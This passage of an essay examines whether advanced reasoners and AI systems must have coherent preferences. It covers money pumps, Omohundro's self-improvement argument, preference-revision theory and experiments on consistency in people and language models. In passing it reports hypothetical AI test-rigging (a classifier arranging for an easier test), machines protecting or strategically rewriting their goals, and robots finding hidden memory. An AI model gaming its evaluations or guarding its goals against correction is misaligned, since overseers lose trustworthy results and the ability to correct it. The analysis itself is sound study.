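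| 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they would rather be certain of a million. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because they are unlikely to win either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But the two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100. On tickets 1–11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4.

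No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite.

These preferences cause trouble when the draw has two stages. Suppose a man who holds them first learns whether his ticket is one of 12–100. If it isn't, he can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. This choice is the same whether he began with the first pair of gambles or the second. If he always takes the million here, he abandons Gamble 4, and if he always takes the risk, he abandons Gamble 1.

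Suppose he always takes the million. A trader can charge him a dollar before the draw to swap Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, and another dollar to swap back if tickets 12–100 are ruled out. Whatever his ticket, he gets Gamble 3's payout minus one or two dollars. If he looks ahead, he will refuse the first swap and lose no money, but he will keep Gamble 3 even though he prefers Gamble 4.

Resolute choice, which also protected the agent with cyclic preferences, gets him what he wants. He sticks to his original plan, so he takes the certain million if he began with the first pair and the risk if he began with the second. Sami Petersen notes that AI safety researchers discuss an informal version of this idea called "updatelessness".

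Gustafsson would object that the man is treating identical choices differently because of tickets he now knows he doesn't have. One defence is that the choices aren't identical. If he began with the first pair and ends up with nothing, he will know that he gave up a guaranteed million, and he may care about that disappointment. But if we describe the outcome as including the disappointment, his preferences may not violate independence. Broome raised the same difficulty about cycles.

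If he cares about how risky the whole gamble is, rather than about disappointment, the violation is real. He then has a reason to judge whole plans, because this kind of risk is a property of the plan and not of any single step. He can examine his preferences, understand how a trader would exploit them, and protect himself by keeping to his plan. His preferences are therefore functional, and they can be reflectively stable if he is still willing to follow the plan once most of the uncertainty is gone. If he isn't, he will want to bind himself in advance, as the time-inconsistent agent did.

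### Values that may not form a system

An agent that changes its mind on day 30 may want to remove the disagreement with its earlier self, but it might consider some of its conflicts correct. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) sets out a case for this based on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, such as liberty and equality, or honesty and kindness. Pluralists hold that these values often conflict, and that no common unit or general rule determines how much of one is worth giving up for another.

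Truths about geography fit together. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and someone who believes the first but denies the second is mistaken. A system that learns from incomplete data can use these connections to fill gaps and correct errors. If pluralists are right, truths about values needn't fit together this way. It may be true both that a doctor ought to attend her daughter's concert, as she promised, and that she ought to stay with a patient who has suddenly become worse. Discovering that she can't do both doesn't show that either belief was false.

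Suppose someone breaks a promise to her daughter in order to stay with a patient. Queloz argues that the value she overruled survives as regret, which may lead her to apologise or make it up to her daughter. If she had discovered that the promise didn't matter, an apology would make little sense. A machine that removed every conflict from its values would therefore lose something true. This is a problem for Steve Petersen's coherence-seeking machine, which might make its values less accurate by making them more coherent.

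Kantians and utilitarians both deny that such conflicts are fundamental. On a Kantian view, if the doctor can't do both things, only one of them was really her duty. A utilitarian will say that both considerations matter only as ways of increasing utility, so she should do whichever increases it more. Queloz's argument depends on rejecting both replies.

The case is also about truths, not preferences. The doctor can have conflicting values and still prefer staying with her patient to going to the concert, and her preferences over all such outcomes might satisfy every axiom. As Queloz points out, even values that have no common unit can be comparable. If she can't rank the two options at all, she has a preferential gap. Unlike the woman choosing a holiday, she has a reason to keep the gap, because as a pluralist she would think that adopting a general ranking misrepresented what was at stake.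 Conflicting values of this kind are functional, since people live with them, and they are reflectively stable in anyone who remains a pluralist after thinking it over.

*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a LessWrong essay, makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence's more abstract goals can't be coherently ordered. The essay starts from the idea that a superintelligence would have to keep making discoveries, and so would have to pursue goals such as "search for new kinds of signal" before it knew what the search would find.

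The essay's model of such a machine has three parts. One turns sensor data into internal variables, another works out how those variables are related, and a third ranks the possible combinations of data and relationships. The ranking always relies on past data, and the world may have changed since. When the machine considers something it has never observed, the right rank for a course of action might be first, fourth or tenth depending on what happens, and the machine may have no evidence about which is more likely.

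The essay's main example is a scientist who decides to search for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, peaceful contact, or just a Nobel Prize. She has no idea which is most likely, but she searches anyway because she values discovery. According to the essay, her preferences are incoherent, yet she isn't following a dominated strategy.

But an action can have a definite place in a ranking even if its result is unpredictable. Someone can prefer buying a lottery ticket to not buying it, though it may make him rich or leave him a dollar poorer. If the scientist values searching for its own sake, a utility function can include that too. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that her choice fits other, coherent utility functions, but argues that this needn't matter. One reader also questioned why the machine would rank combinations of data and models rather than states of the world,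 as one would expect.

The scientist's ignorance of the probabilities is a better reason to doubt that she has a complete ranking. Suppose the search itself is worth 5 to her, peaceful contact 50 and an invasion −100. She gives peaceful contact a 1% chance. The expected value of searching is 5 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.5 if an invasion also has a 1% chance, but 5 + 0.5 − 10 = −4.5 if it has a 10% chance. If she has no reason to favour either estimate, she may be unable to rank searching against staying at home.

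That would make her preferences incomplete, but it wouldn't create a cycle or make her rank the search in two places at once. Richard Bradley's theory can represent an agent like her with a set of probability and utility functions. Sami Petersen's proofs cover only agents with definite probabilities, so they don't guarantee that she can avoid dominated strategies. She may also become able to rank her options as she learns more. If she found out that the chance of an invasion was 1%, she would prefer to search, although what she discovered might leave her with new options that she couldn't rank.

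## Whether reflection removes inconsistency

An agent may work well with inconsistent preferences and still get rid of them once it examines them. Bob lived with his craving for alcohol until he could edit his own code, and then he deleted the craving. If capable machines examine and edit themselves, they might remove their inconsistencies in the same way. The argument's fourth premise could then be roughly right even though cyclic preferences don't stop a reasoner from working.

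To remove a conflict among its preferences, an agent has to notice the conflict, judge that it is a fault, choose a repair and carry it out. It can fail at any of these steps.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that self-improving machines will succeed. Omohundro (2008) held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which are tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. One is a drive to act more like the rational agents of economics. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on that paper, argued roughly as follows:

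1. A system with a goal benefits from improving itself, because a faster algorithm or a better way of learning will help it for the rest of its existence.
2. Changing itself is also dangerous, because a change that subtly altered its goals would make it work against its present goals from then on. It will therefore study itself and make its goals explicit first.
3. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return, by its own standards.
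4. A self-improving system therefore has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, as long as this doesn't cost too much.

Omohundro's example of irrationality is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He drives in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving his situation.

Markets and evolution also create pressure against irrationality, since competitors take money from irrational traders and rival species exploit irrational behaviour. But this pressure affects only weaknesses that others are already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a machine examining its own structure would also look for weaknesses that nobody had found yet.

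The third step is too strong, because agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies, and those with cyclic preferences can escape the known money pumps by sticking to a plan. The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third alone. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximise expected utility. An agent can be vulnerable to losses without knowing it, minding it or being able to fix it.

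AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what has to be true, at least roughly, before the threat of losses will change an agent from within:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent.
- The agent can alter its own preferences.

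AI Impacts calls the resulting pressure a "coherence force" and allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

### Noticing the conflict

An agent that keeps its preferences in a table can easily find a cycle. If it has a strict preference between every pair of 100 options, it can count how many others each option beats. A consistent ranking gives counts from 99 down to 0, with no repeats, and any cycle makes at least two of the counts equal.

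Few agents have such a table. A machine that described possible futures by 300 yes-or-no features would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ futures to compare, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It could have many preference cycles that it never came across, but they would rarely harm it because it would rarely face the choices involved.

The machine could remove all its preference cycles, including those it hadn't found, by giving every future a score and always choosing the one with the highest score. But it would first have to decide how to score them, and a careless scoring rule could change its goals, which Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would try to avoid.

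A reasoner may also find a conflict among its preferences and sensibly leave it alone. Suppose a delivery robot's cyclic preferences among three parking bays cost it three cents of electricity a week, and reviewing its own code would cost $50 in computing time. The review would take about 32 years to pay for itself. The robot could save the electricity more cheaply by parking once and staying there.

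Some flaws disappear without the agent noticing them. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined a machine hard-coded to be certain that 51 is a prime number. No evidence can change this belief, even though 51 is 3 × 17. When the machine builds a successor, it doesn't hard-code the belief, because it expects any competent reasoner to confirm that 51 is prime. The successor then does the division and finds that 51 is not prime.

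Reflection removes other flaws only in part. Another commenter described a machine that always cares only about the next hour. It would build a successor that cared only about the first hour after the successor was created. The successor's concern would no longer shift as time passed, but it would still be limited to one arbitrary hour, much as the time-inconsistent agent that edited its discounting kept its special concern for day 0.

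### How rational the agent must already be

In 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger used the name "convergent rationality" for the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. He doubted this idea because he thought Omohundro's argument assumes an AI already rational enough to want to become more rational.

Krueger's main example is a program that learns to classify data. Suppose it labels photographs as cats or dogs, and some are too blurred for anyone to label reliably. Getting better at labelling won't bring it to 100% accuracy, but arranging for the test to contain only cats could, and a rational agent that wanted accuracy above all would try to do that. In Krueger's experience, ordinary classifiers don't try this even when they can. Further training makes them better at labelling photographs but doesn't seem to make them any more likely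 to tamper with the test.

Krueger compares the limits of self-improvement to counting. In mathematics, ω is the first number after all the whole numbers. Someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 will eventually pass any whole number but never reach ω. Similarly, an agent might make one improvement after another without ever reaching a kind of rationality that it would have had to start with.

He also recognises that something outside the agent could get it past such a limit. OpenAI researchers trained simulated robots whose control program had no memory, and came to believe that some of them were storing information in the positions of their arms. This could happen without the robots wanting a memory, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, and keeping an arm in a certain position could have helped. Training might similarly remove an inconsistency that lowered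 reward, but it would have no tendency to remove one that didn't.

The commenter who described the machine with the false belief about 51 conceded that it was "almost rational", since it was a fully rational agent with one small flaw added. Such a machine already has everything it needs to correct itself, so the example is much weaker evidence about agents that are inconsistent in many ways, as people are.

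### Why an inconsistent agent would want to change

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, has raised a puzzle about the agent's motive. Suppose the traveller drives from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and each trip costs him $1. We would say he lost $3 for nothing, but he preferred each trip to staying where he was, so from his point of view the $3 also bought three improvements. Grace asks why the loss should make him change his preferences, when he could conclude from the improvements that the loss was good.

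In another of her examples, someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They can exchange $1 for an apple and the apple for $2, or do the reverse, without minding either step. If their indifference carries over from one swap to the next, they are indifferent between $1 and $2, and more swaps will make them indifferent between any two sums of money. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to them, it is worth both one apple and two apples. They can infer that it would be better to become more coherent, but also that it would be better to become less so.

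Grace doesn't think people are like this. She observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to consider themselves indifferent to everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She wants an explanation of why, preferably one that would also apply to an alien or artificial mind.

Part of the answer to the puzzle is that the traveller can get from "each trip was an improvement" to "the whole tour was an improvement" only by assuming that "better than" is transitive. If he doesn't assume this, he can't infer that the tour was good overall, and he has a reason to regret it because he prefers being in Memphis to being in Memphis and $3 poorer. If he does assume it, he already accepts a standard that his preferences violate.

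But a reason to regret the tour isn't a reason to change his preferences, since he could stay at home. Changing them also has a drawback by his present standards. If he reverses his preference for Chicago over Memphis, he will later turn down a move from Memphis to Chicago, and he now thinks turning it down would be a mistake. Reversing either of his other preferences has the same kind of drawback.

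An agent's other wants can give it a reason to remove a cycle in its preferences. Suppose the traveller is saving for a house, and his desire for the house isn't part of any cycle. He can see that his preferences among cities are delaying the purchase, which gives him a reason to change them that doesn't depend on which city is best. Omohundro's argument is therefore fairly convincing when an agent is mostly consistent and its remaining inconsistencies seriously hinder its other goals. An agent whose preferences all conflicted would have no settled want by which to judge the rest.

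### Three ways out of a cycle

If the traveller decides to get rid of his cycle, the smallest change he can make is to reverse one of his three preferences. He can do this in three ways:

| Preference he reverses | New ranking, best first | Where he settles |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis, New York, Chicago | Memphis |
| Memphis over New York | New York, Chicago, Memphis | New York |
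| New York over Chicago | Chicago, Memphis, New York | Chicago |

Each of these rankings is consistent and keeps two of his original preferences. The other three possible rankings keep only one. So even if he wants to be consistent and to change as little as possible, he has no reason to choose any one of the first three over the others.

A cleverer rule for removing cycles wouldn't help if it used only the pattern of his preferences, for the same reason that the axioms couldn't determine a choice between patients and paperclips. If we rename Memphis as New York, New York as Chicago, and Chicago as Memphis, his cycle stays the same, but each of the three rankings turns into another one. Such a rule could make his preferences transitive only by making him indifferent among the cities or unable to compare any of them, and either way he would lose all three original preferences.

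So he needs something other than consistency to decide which preference to give up. He could give up the weakest. If he would pay $300 to live in Memphis rather than New York, $200 for New York rather than Chicago, but only $20 for Chicago rather than Memphis, that would be the last one. He could also look at his reasons, and give up his preference for Chicago over Memphis if it was based on a job that no longer exists.

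An accident could determine how a machine resolves a cycle in its preferences. Imagine a program that reads its stored preferences in order and reverses the first one that completes a cycle. If its list begins with Memphis over New York and then New York over Chicago, it will reverse the third preference, Chicago over Memphis, and settle in Memphis. If the list begins with New York over Chicago and then Chicago over Memphis, it will reverse Memphis over New York and settle in New York. Whoever arranged the list has chosen the city, probably without meaning to.

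Whether a machine's irrational wants can last is connected to where its wants come from. The fourth premise implies that a reasoner will undermine its inconsistent preferences, but it doesn't determine what will replace them. A machine that cared only about the standards of rationality would have a reason to leave the cycle but no reason to prefer any particular way out. It could even satisfy those standards by no longer caring which city it went to. To end up preferring one city, it would need some other want, or a procedure that happened to favour one.

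An agent's existing preferences usually narrow the preferences it could end up with. AI Impacts considers a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly 12 blue ones than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. This is plausible, but the creature's original preferences don't explain why it should settle on 12 rather than 13.

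The traveller could also become consistent without settling anywhere, by coming to value driving round the three cities. Any behaviour, including his, fits some utility function. AI Impacts thinks that agents who change their preferences to become coherent will rarely end up with preferences like this, because they usually start out caring about more ordinary things.

### Ranking the preferences themselves

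*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) develops a formal method for choosing between repairs, based on belief revision theory. That theory studies how to accept new information without giving up more old beliefs than necessary, and "AGM" stands for the theory's three founders.

We can apply their main example to the traveller. Suppose that he starts with a consistent ranking of Memphis, New York and Chicago, in that order. He then promises his mother that he will put Chicago ahead of Memphis. Haret and Wallner assume that the agent must accept the new preference, so he can't restore consistency by dropping it. He has three options:

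- If he keeps his preference for Memphis over New York, his new ranking is Chicago, Memphis, New York.
- If he keeps his preference for New York over Chicago, it is New York, Chicago, Memphis.
- If he keeps neither, he is left only with his preference for Chicago over Memphis.

The economist Amartya Sen suggested that we can understand conflicts among preferences by ranking the preferences themselves. Haret and Wallner use such a ranking to decide which preferences the traveller should keep. If his preference for Memphis over New York ranks higher than his preference for New York over Chicago, he keeps the first. If the two are tied, he gives up both.

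The method also works for longer lists. The agent starts with the new preference and all the old ones that don't conflict with it. It then goes through the conflicting ones level by level, starting with the most important, and adds those at each level unless this would create a cycle. In a list of four cities, for example, the traveller's promise about Chicago and Memphis wouldn't change his preference for Chicago over a fourth city that he ranked last.

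Haret and Wallner prove that anyone who revises their preferences according to a set of plausible principles acts as if guided by a ranking of their old preferences. They don't recommend any particular ranking, and want only to ensure that the agent chooses coherently. The method therefore needs a new preference that the agent must accept and a ranking of the old ones, and consistency provides neither. That ranking must also be free of cycles, or the agent's preferences among its preferences will be inconsistent too.

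An agent might hope to avoid relying on its own rankings by asking which options really are better. *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers an agent who accepts transitivity as a principle of rationality but finds that the preferences he expresses violate it. He also believes that some options are better than others regardless of what he prefers. It seems reasonable to require that his beliefs about which options are better influence how he changes his preferences.

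The paper proves that if an agent's beliefs about what is better influence how he repairs his intransitive preferences in a way that satisfies two natural conditions, and there are infinitely many options, he must end up indifferent between all the options except two. His preferences are then transitive, but he has lost nearly all of them. This result is more relevant to an agent with preferences about every possible sum of money or length of life, if we treat these as varying continuously, than to one choosing among three cities, where the proof doesn't apply. To keep more of his preferences, an agent with infinitely many options would have to let his beliefs influence the repair in a way that breaks one of the conditions.

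### Whether reasoning can carry out the repair

Even an agent that has decided how to repair an inconsistency may be unable to do so by reasoning. John Broome has asked whether someone who knows what rationality requires can reason their way to satisfying it. Writers on rationality often seem to assume that they can. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) formalized his question mathematically in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* and found that the answer depends on the kind of requirement.

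Broome thinks of reasoning as a conscious process that follows rules. It starts from attitudes we have, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences, and produces a new one. For example, a woman who intends to swim and believes that she must undress to do so can reason, "So I shall undress." In the formal model, a reasoning rule is a pair (P, c), where P is a set of attitudes and c is a further attitude. If the agent has everything in P, the rule adds c. No rule removes an attitude or starts from the absence of one.

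Dietrich and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If you have certain attitudes, you also have a further one. | If you prefer Memphis to New York and New York to Chicago, you prefer Memphis to Chicago. | Yes |
| Consistency | You don't have certain attitudes together. | You don't prefer Memphis to New York and also New York to Memphis. | No |
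| Completeness | You have at least one of certain attitudes. | You prefer Memphis or New York, or are indifferent between them. | Usually only by risking inconsistency |

Closedness requirements have the same form as reasoning rules. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, for any theory of rationality, some set of reasoning rules satisfies all the theory's closedness requirements without making a consistent agent inconsistent.

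No set of rules can guarantee that an agent meets a consistency requirement, because someone with two conflicting attitudes has to lose one of them, and reasoning only adds attitudes. For example, he may conclude that he ought not to prefer New York to Memphis, but he then holds this new belief and still has the old preference.

Reasoning can even make a cycle worse. If the traveller keeps applying the transitivity rule, he will add the reverse of each of his three preferences and end up preferring each city to itself, as Rex did with vegetables. He will then satisfy transitivity, but with three pairs of contradictory preferences instead of one cycle.

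Completeness is difficult because reasoning can't start from a missing preference. Suppose a woman prefers New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, but hasn't compared Memphis with New York. The rule "always prefer Memphis to New York" would fill the gap, but it would also give her the traveller's cycle. More generally, Dietrich and colleagues prove that if each attitude that could fill a gap would make some consistent agent inconsistent, no set of rules can always fill the gap without sometimes creating an inconsistency.

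They allow that people can still lose their contradictions. Reasoning may remove the grounds for an attitude, which then fades by itself. Some attitudes may lapse unless something renews them, so a person who comes to believe that the sun is out may stop believing that it is raining. An attitude that someone has consciously formed may also displace an unconscious one. In each case, though, the last step in removing the contradiction is automatic.

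The negative results depend on Broome's account of reasoning. Theories of belief revision let a reasoner remove beliefs, and Dietrich and colleagues accept that the difficulty disappears if reasoning can produce and start from absences. A machine that stores its preferences in a table could have a routine that deletes entries. For such a machine, the results mainly show that somebody, or some training process, has to supply the routine. As in Carroll's regress, adding another sentence about what the machine ought to do won't make the machine act on it.

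Deleting a preference is harder in a system that doesn't store its preferences as separate entries. Removing one from a trained neural network means changing weights that also affect much else. Omohundro expects that a sufficiently intelligent machine will get around any barrier to changing itself, perhaps by building another machine to do what it can't. That may be true of a machine that wants the change and is capable enough to make it, but many less capable systems could know about an inconsistency and be unable to remove it.

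Dietrich and colleagues also discuss Buridan's ass, the animal in an old philosophical story that starves halfway between two identical bales of hay. Broome says the ass can reason its way to intending to go left or to intending to go right, and is free to choose which. They object that nothing in his account stops it from forming both intentions, and that reasoning can't then remove one of them.

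An agent with three equally good ways to repair a cycle is in a similar position. It could pick one at random, but if it made all three repairs, it would reverse every preference in the cycle. The traveller would then prefer Memphis to Chicago, Chicago to New York, and New York to Memphis, and could start driving round in the opposite direction.

### Changing preferences that are already consistent

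Consistent preferences are usually stable under reflection. Omohundro describes a machine that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would destroy what it now values, so it has a strong reason to protect its goal. But an agent can sometimes serve its current preferences by giving them up.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses a country with nuclear weapons that wants as few people as possible to be harmed. Its enemy will attack unless it expects retaliation. After an attack, retaliation would only kill more people, so a country with these preferences wouldn't retaliate. If the enemy knows this, the country can't deter the attack.

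Suppose that without deterrence there is a 50% chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. With deterrence, the chance falls to 1%, but an attack followed by retaliation would kill 100 million. Expected deaths are 5 million without deterrence and 1 million with it. A country that wants to minimise harm therefore has a reason to become one that would retaliate.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that the country should adopt a disposition to retaliate, even though retaliating would go against its preferences. MacIntosh argues that it should instead change its preferences, so that it prefers retaliation for its own sake if someone attacks. The change is the best choice by its old preferences, and retaliation would be the best choice by its new ones, so it never has to act against the preferences it has at the time.

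MacIntosh argues that the country has no reason to drop its new preference if an attack comes anyway, even though it acquired the preference only as a means of preventing one. In his view, thinking otherwise confuses the reason for acquiring a preference with what the preference is for. The country now wants retaliation itself. It no longer prefers to minimise harm after an attack, so that preference cannot give it a reason to change back.

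Another objection is that the enemy may have been committed to attacking no matter what the country preferred. Retaliating would then be pointless even as part of a policy of deterrence. MacIntosh answers that the country's new preference should be to retaliate only against attackers that its readiness to retaliate could have deterred.

The country's preferences can satisfy every axiom before and after the change. Omohundro describes the same kind of case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which a machine might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and then reveal it to its rivals. He lists this as one of a few exceptions to his claim that AIs will protect their utility functions.

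An agent can also benefit from deleting a preference. The commenter who described the machine with a false belief about 51 gave the example of a paperclip maximiser that also assigns a utility of −10,000 to any future in which a certain long string of characters appears on paper. Nobody would print the string by chance, but someone who inspected the machine's preferences could threaten to print it unless the machine obeyed. If the machine builds a successor without this preference, nobody will have a reason to make the threat, and the string will almost certainly never appear.

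The preference was odd but consistent, and the machine removed it because doing so would help satisfy it. As with deterrence, this works only if others can find out the machine's preferences. They might still threaten the successor if they suspected it had secretly kept the preference.

The same reasoning could lead a consistent agent to become inconsistent. Suppose a rich eccentric offers $1,000 a year to any machine that can show it has cyclic preferences among ice creams. A machine that wants money and expects to lose only $10 a year to traders has a good reason to give itself these preferences, and to keep them each time it reviews its own code.

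## Experiments on consistency in people and language models

Psychologists and economists have looked for inconsistent preferences in people for more than half a century, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models. If inconsistency undermines a reasoner, people and models that work well should show little of it, or should lose it once they notice it.

### Cycles in people's choices

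In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to produce cyclic preferences. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each step along the range offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize. Students saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked much alike. Some students usually chose the larger prize between neighbours, but the better chance between the gambles at the two ends. Their most frequent choices formed a cycle, like those of the coffee drinker who can't taste a single lump of sugar.

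Tversky had selected eight of 18 students because they showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. His experiment is therefore evidence that some people can produce such cycles, but not that most do.

It is also hard to tell a cycle from a change of mind. Tversky's students faced each pair many times and didn't always choose the same way. Suppose a woman's ranking of drinks depends on her mood, and she holds each of these rankings, from best to worst, a third of the time: tea, coffee, cocoa; coffee, cocoa, tea; and cocoa, tea, coffee. She will choose tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea two times out of three each. Her most frequent choices form a cycle, although her preferences are never cyclic at any moment.

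The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues made this objection in 2011, arguing that researchers should check whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee over cocoa 90% of the time. She must then have both preferences at least 80% of the time, so if her rankings are always transitive, she should choose tea over cocoa at least that often. If she does so only 10% of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain her choices. Regenwetter's group found that people's choices largely passed such checks. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites research that found transitivity in human choice, including moral judgment, under suitable statistical models.

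This weakens the evidence that people have cyclic preferences, but it doesn't mean they are fully consistent. A woman who moves among three rankings might still pay to swap her tea for coffee in one mood and pay to swap back in another.

### Choosing, pricing and correcting

People also give conflicting answers when an experimenter asks about the same preference in two ways. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

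The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested whether the reversals would disappear with real money at stake. One pair of bets in their 1979 study was:

- a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1;
- an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

The expected values are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many subjects preferred the safer bet but asked for more money for the riskier one.

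Suppose a man prefers the safer of two bets but values it at $3.70 and the riskier one at $5. If he will buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell him the riskier bet for $5, let him exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.70. The man has then lost $1.30 and owns neither bet. But his preferences may not be cyclic. He may have priced the riskier bet too high because thinking about a price drew his attention to its $16 prize.

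Whatever the explanation, Grether and Plott's subjects could function perfectly well with conflicting answers, and they might never notice the conflict.

In an experiment published in 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked subjects which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that gave them a reason to answer sincerely. The subjects then chose among lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Many subjects revised their choices to fit the axiom, which suggests that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. Others left the conflict as it was.

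This is some of the best human evidence for the fourth premise, because reflection did remove inconsistencies. But the subjects who revised their choices already accepted the axiom, and someone else had found the conflict for them. The subjects who kept the conflict through one laboratory session might have resolved it with more time or higher stakes, so their choices don't show that an inconsistency can survive full reflection.

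### Moral rankings in language models

An experimenter has to ask a person the same question repeatedly to estimate how often they would choose A over B, but can read the probability of each answer directly from many language models. Wasson and colleagues used these probabilities to test five models between January and April 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

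Each question described two wrongs, in one sentence each, and asked the model for the number of the worse one. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety. Wasson and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles fitted the model's more likely answer to every question. If coin flips had decided the answers, a ranking would fit only about 1 set in 416, because 21 pairs can be settled in about 2.1 million ways and only 5,040 of those are rankings. But the models rarely followed their rankings firmly. A model gave at least 90% probability to the answer its ranking required in only 8 of the 60 sets, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those. A mixture of rankings,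 like the tea drinker's, fitted only 13 sets.

When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two descriptions, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs. With the same descriptions in the opposite order, it ranked physical harm second from last and nearly reversed the rest of its ranking.

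A preference for whichever description comes first can create a ranking. Suppose a researcher lists seven wrongs and presents them in pairs, always starting with the one higher on the list. A model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list perfectly, and if every pair is swapped, it will reproduce the list backwards. Its choices are transitive both times but have nothing to do with morality.

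Averaging over orders removes this bias but can create a different illusion. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking when Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 of their sets. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people in an earlier study had done. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. An invented example shows how this can happen:

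| | Harm worse than unfairness | Unfairness worse than disloyalty | Harm worse than disloyalty | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | Harm, unfairness, disloyalty |

Two cycles have averaged out to a tidy ranking that the model followed on neither occasion.

Some of the variation between sets may be reasonable, since a model could sensibly judge that serious disloyalty is worse than minor unfairness but that minor disloyalty isn't. Changes that depend only on the order are harder to defend, though people's moral judgments show order effects too. Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason before answering, so the answers are closer to first reactions than to considered views.

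### Improving one of the options

A model's choices can fit a ranking of the options it has seen without showing any stable concern for what makes those options good. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested for such concern by improving an option and checking whether models chose it more often. If a model prefers A to B and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it should prefer A+ to B. If it chooses B instead, its choices form a cycle.

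The experiment used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from worst to best. One ladder might describe better and better protection for an endangered species. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and comparison statement if it never chose the ladder's statement less often as the statement improved.

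When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But across 16 model configurations, they passed the test against unrelated statements only 59.5% of the time. Six of the models were tested both with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
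| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent, with the largest gains where consistency was lowest. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, so consistency didn't simply increase with size.

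The pass rate can make a model look worse than it is, because a fall from 50% to 45% at a single step counts as a failure. But a model that rejected every version of a statement would pass without responding to the improvements, because its acceptance rate would stay at 0%. This may have raised the pass rate of Opus 4.6, whose acceptance rates were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its results showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest figure for any configuration.

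A failure needn't mean that the model has cyclic preferences, either. The woman who couldn't rank Rome against Norway might pick Rome without breakfast over Norway one day and Norway over Rome with breakfast the next. Her choices would look like a cycle, although she has only a preferential gap. This design can't distinguish a gap from a cycle, because the model must answer "A" or "B."

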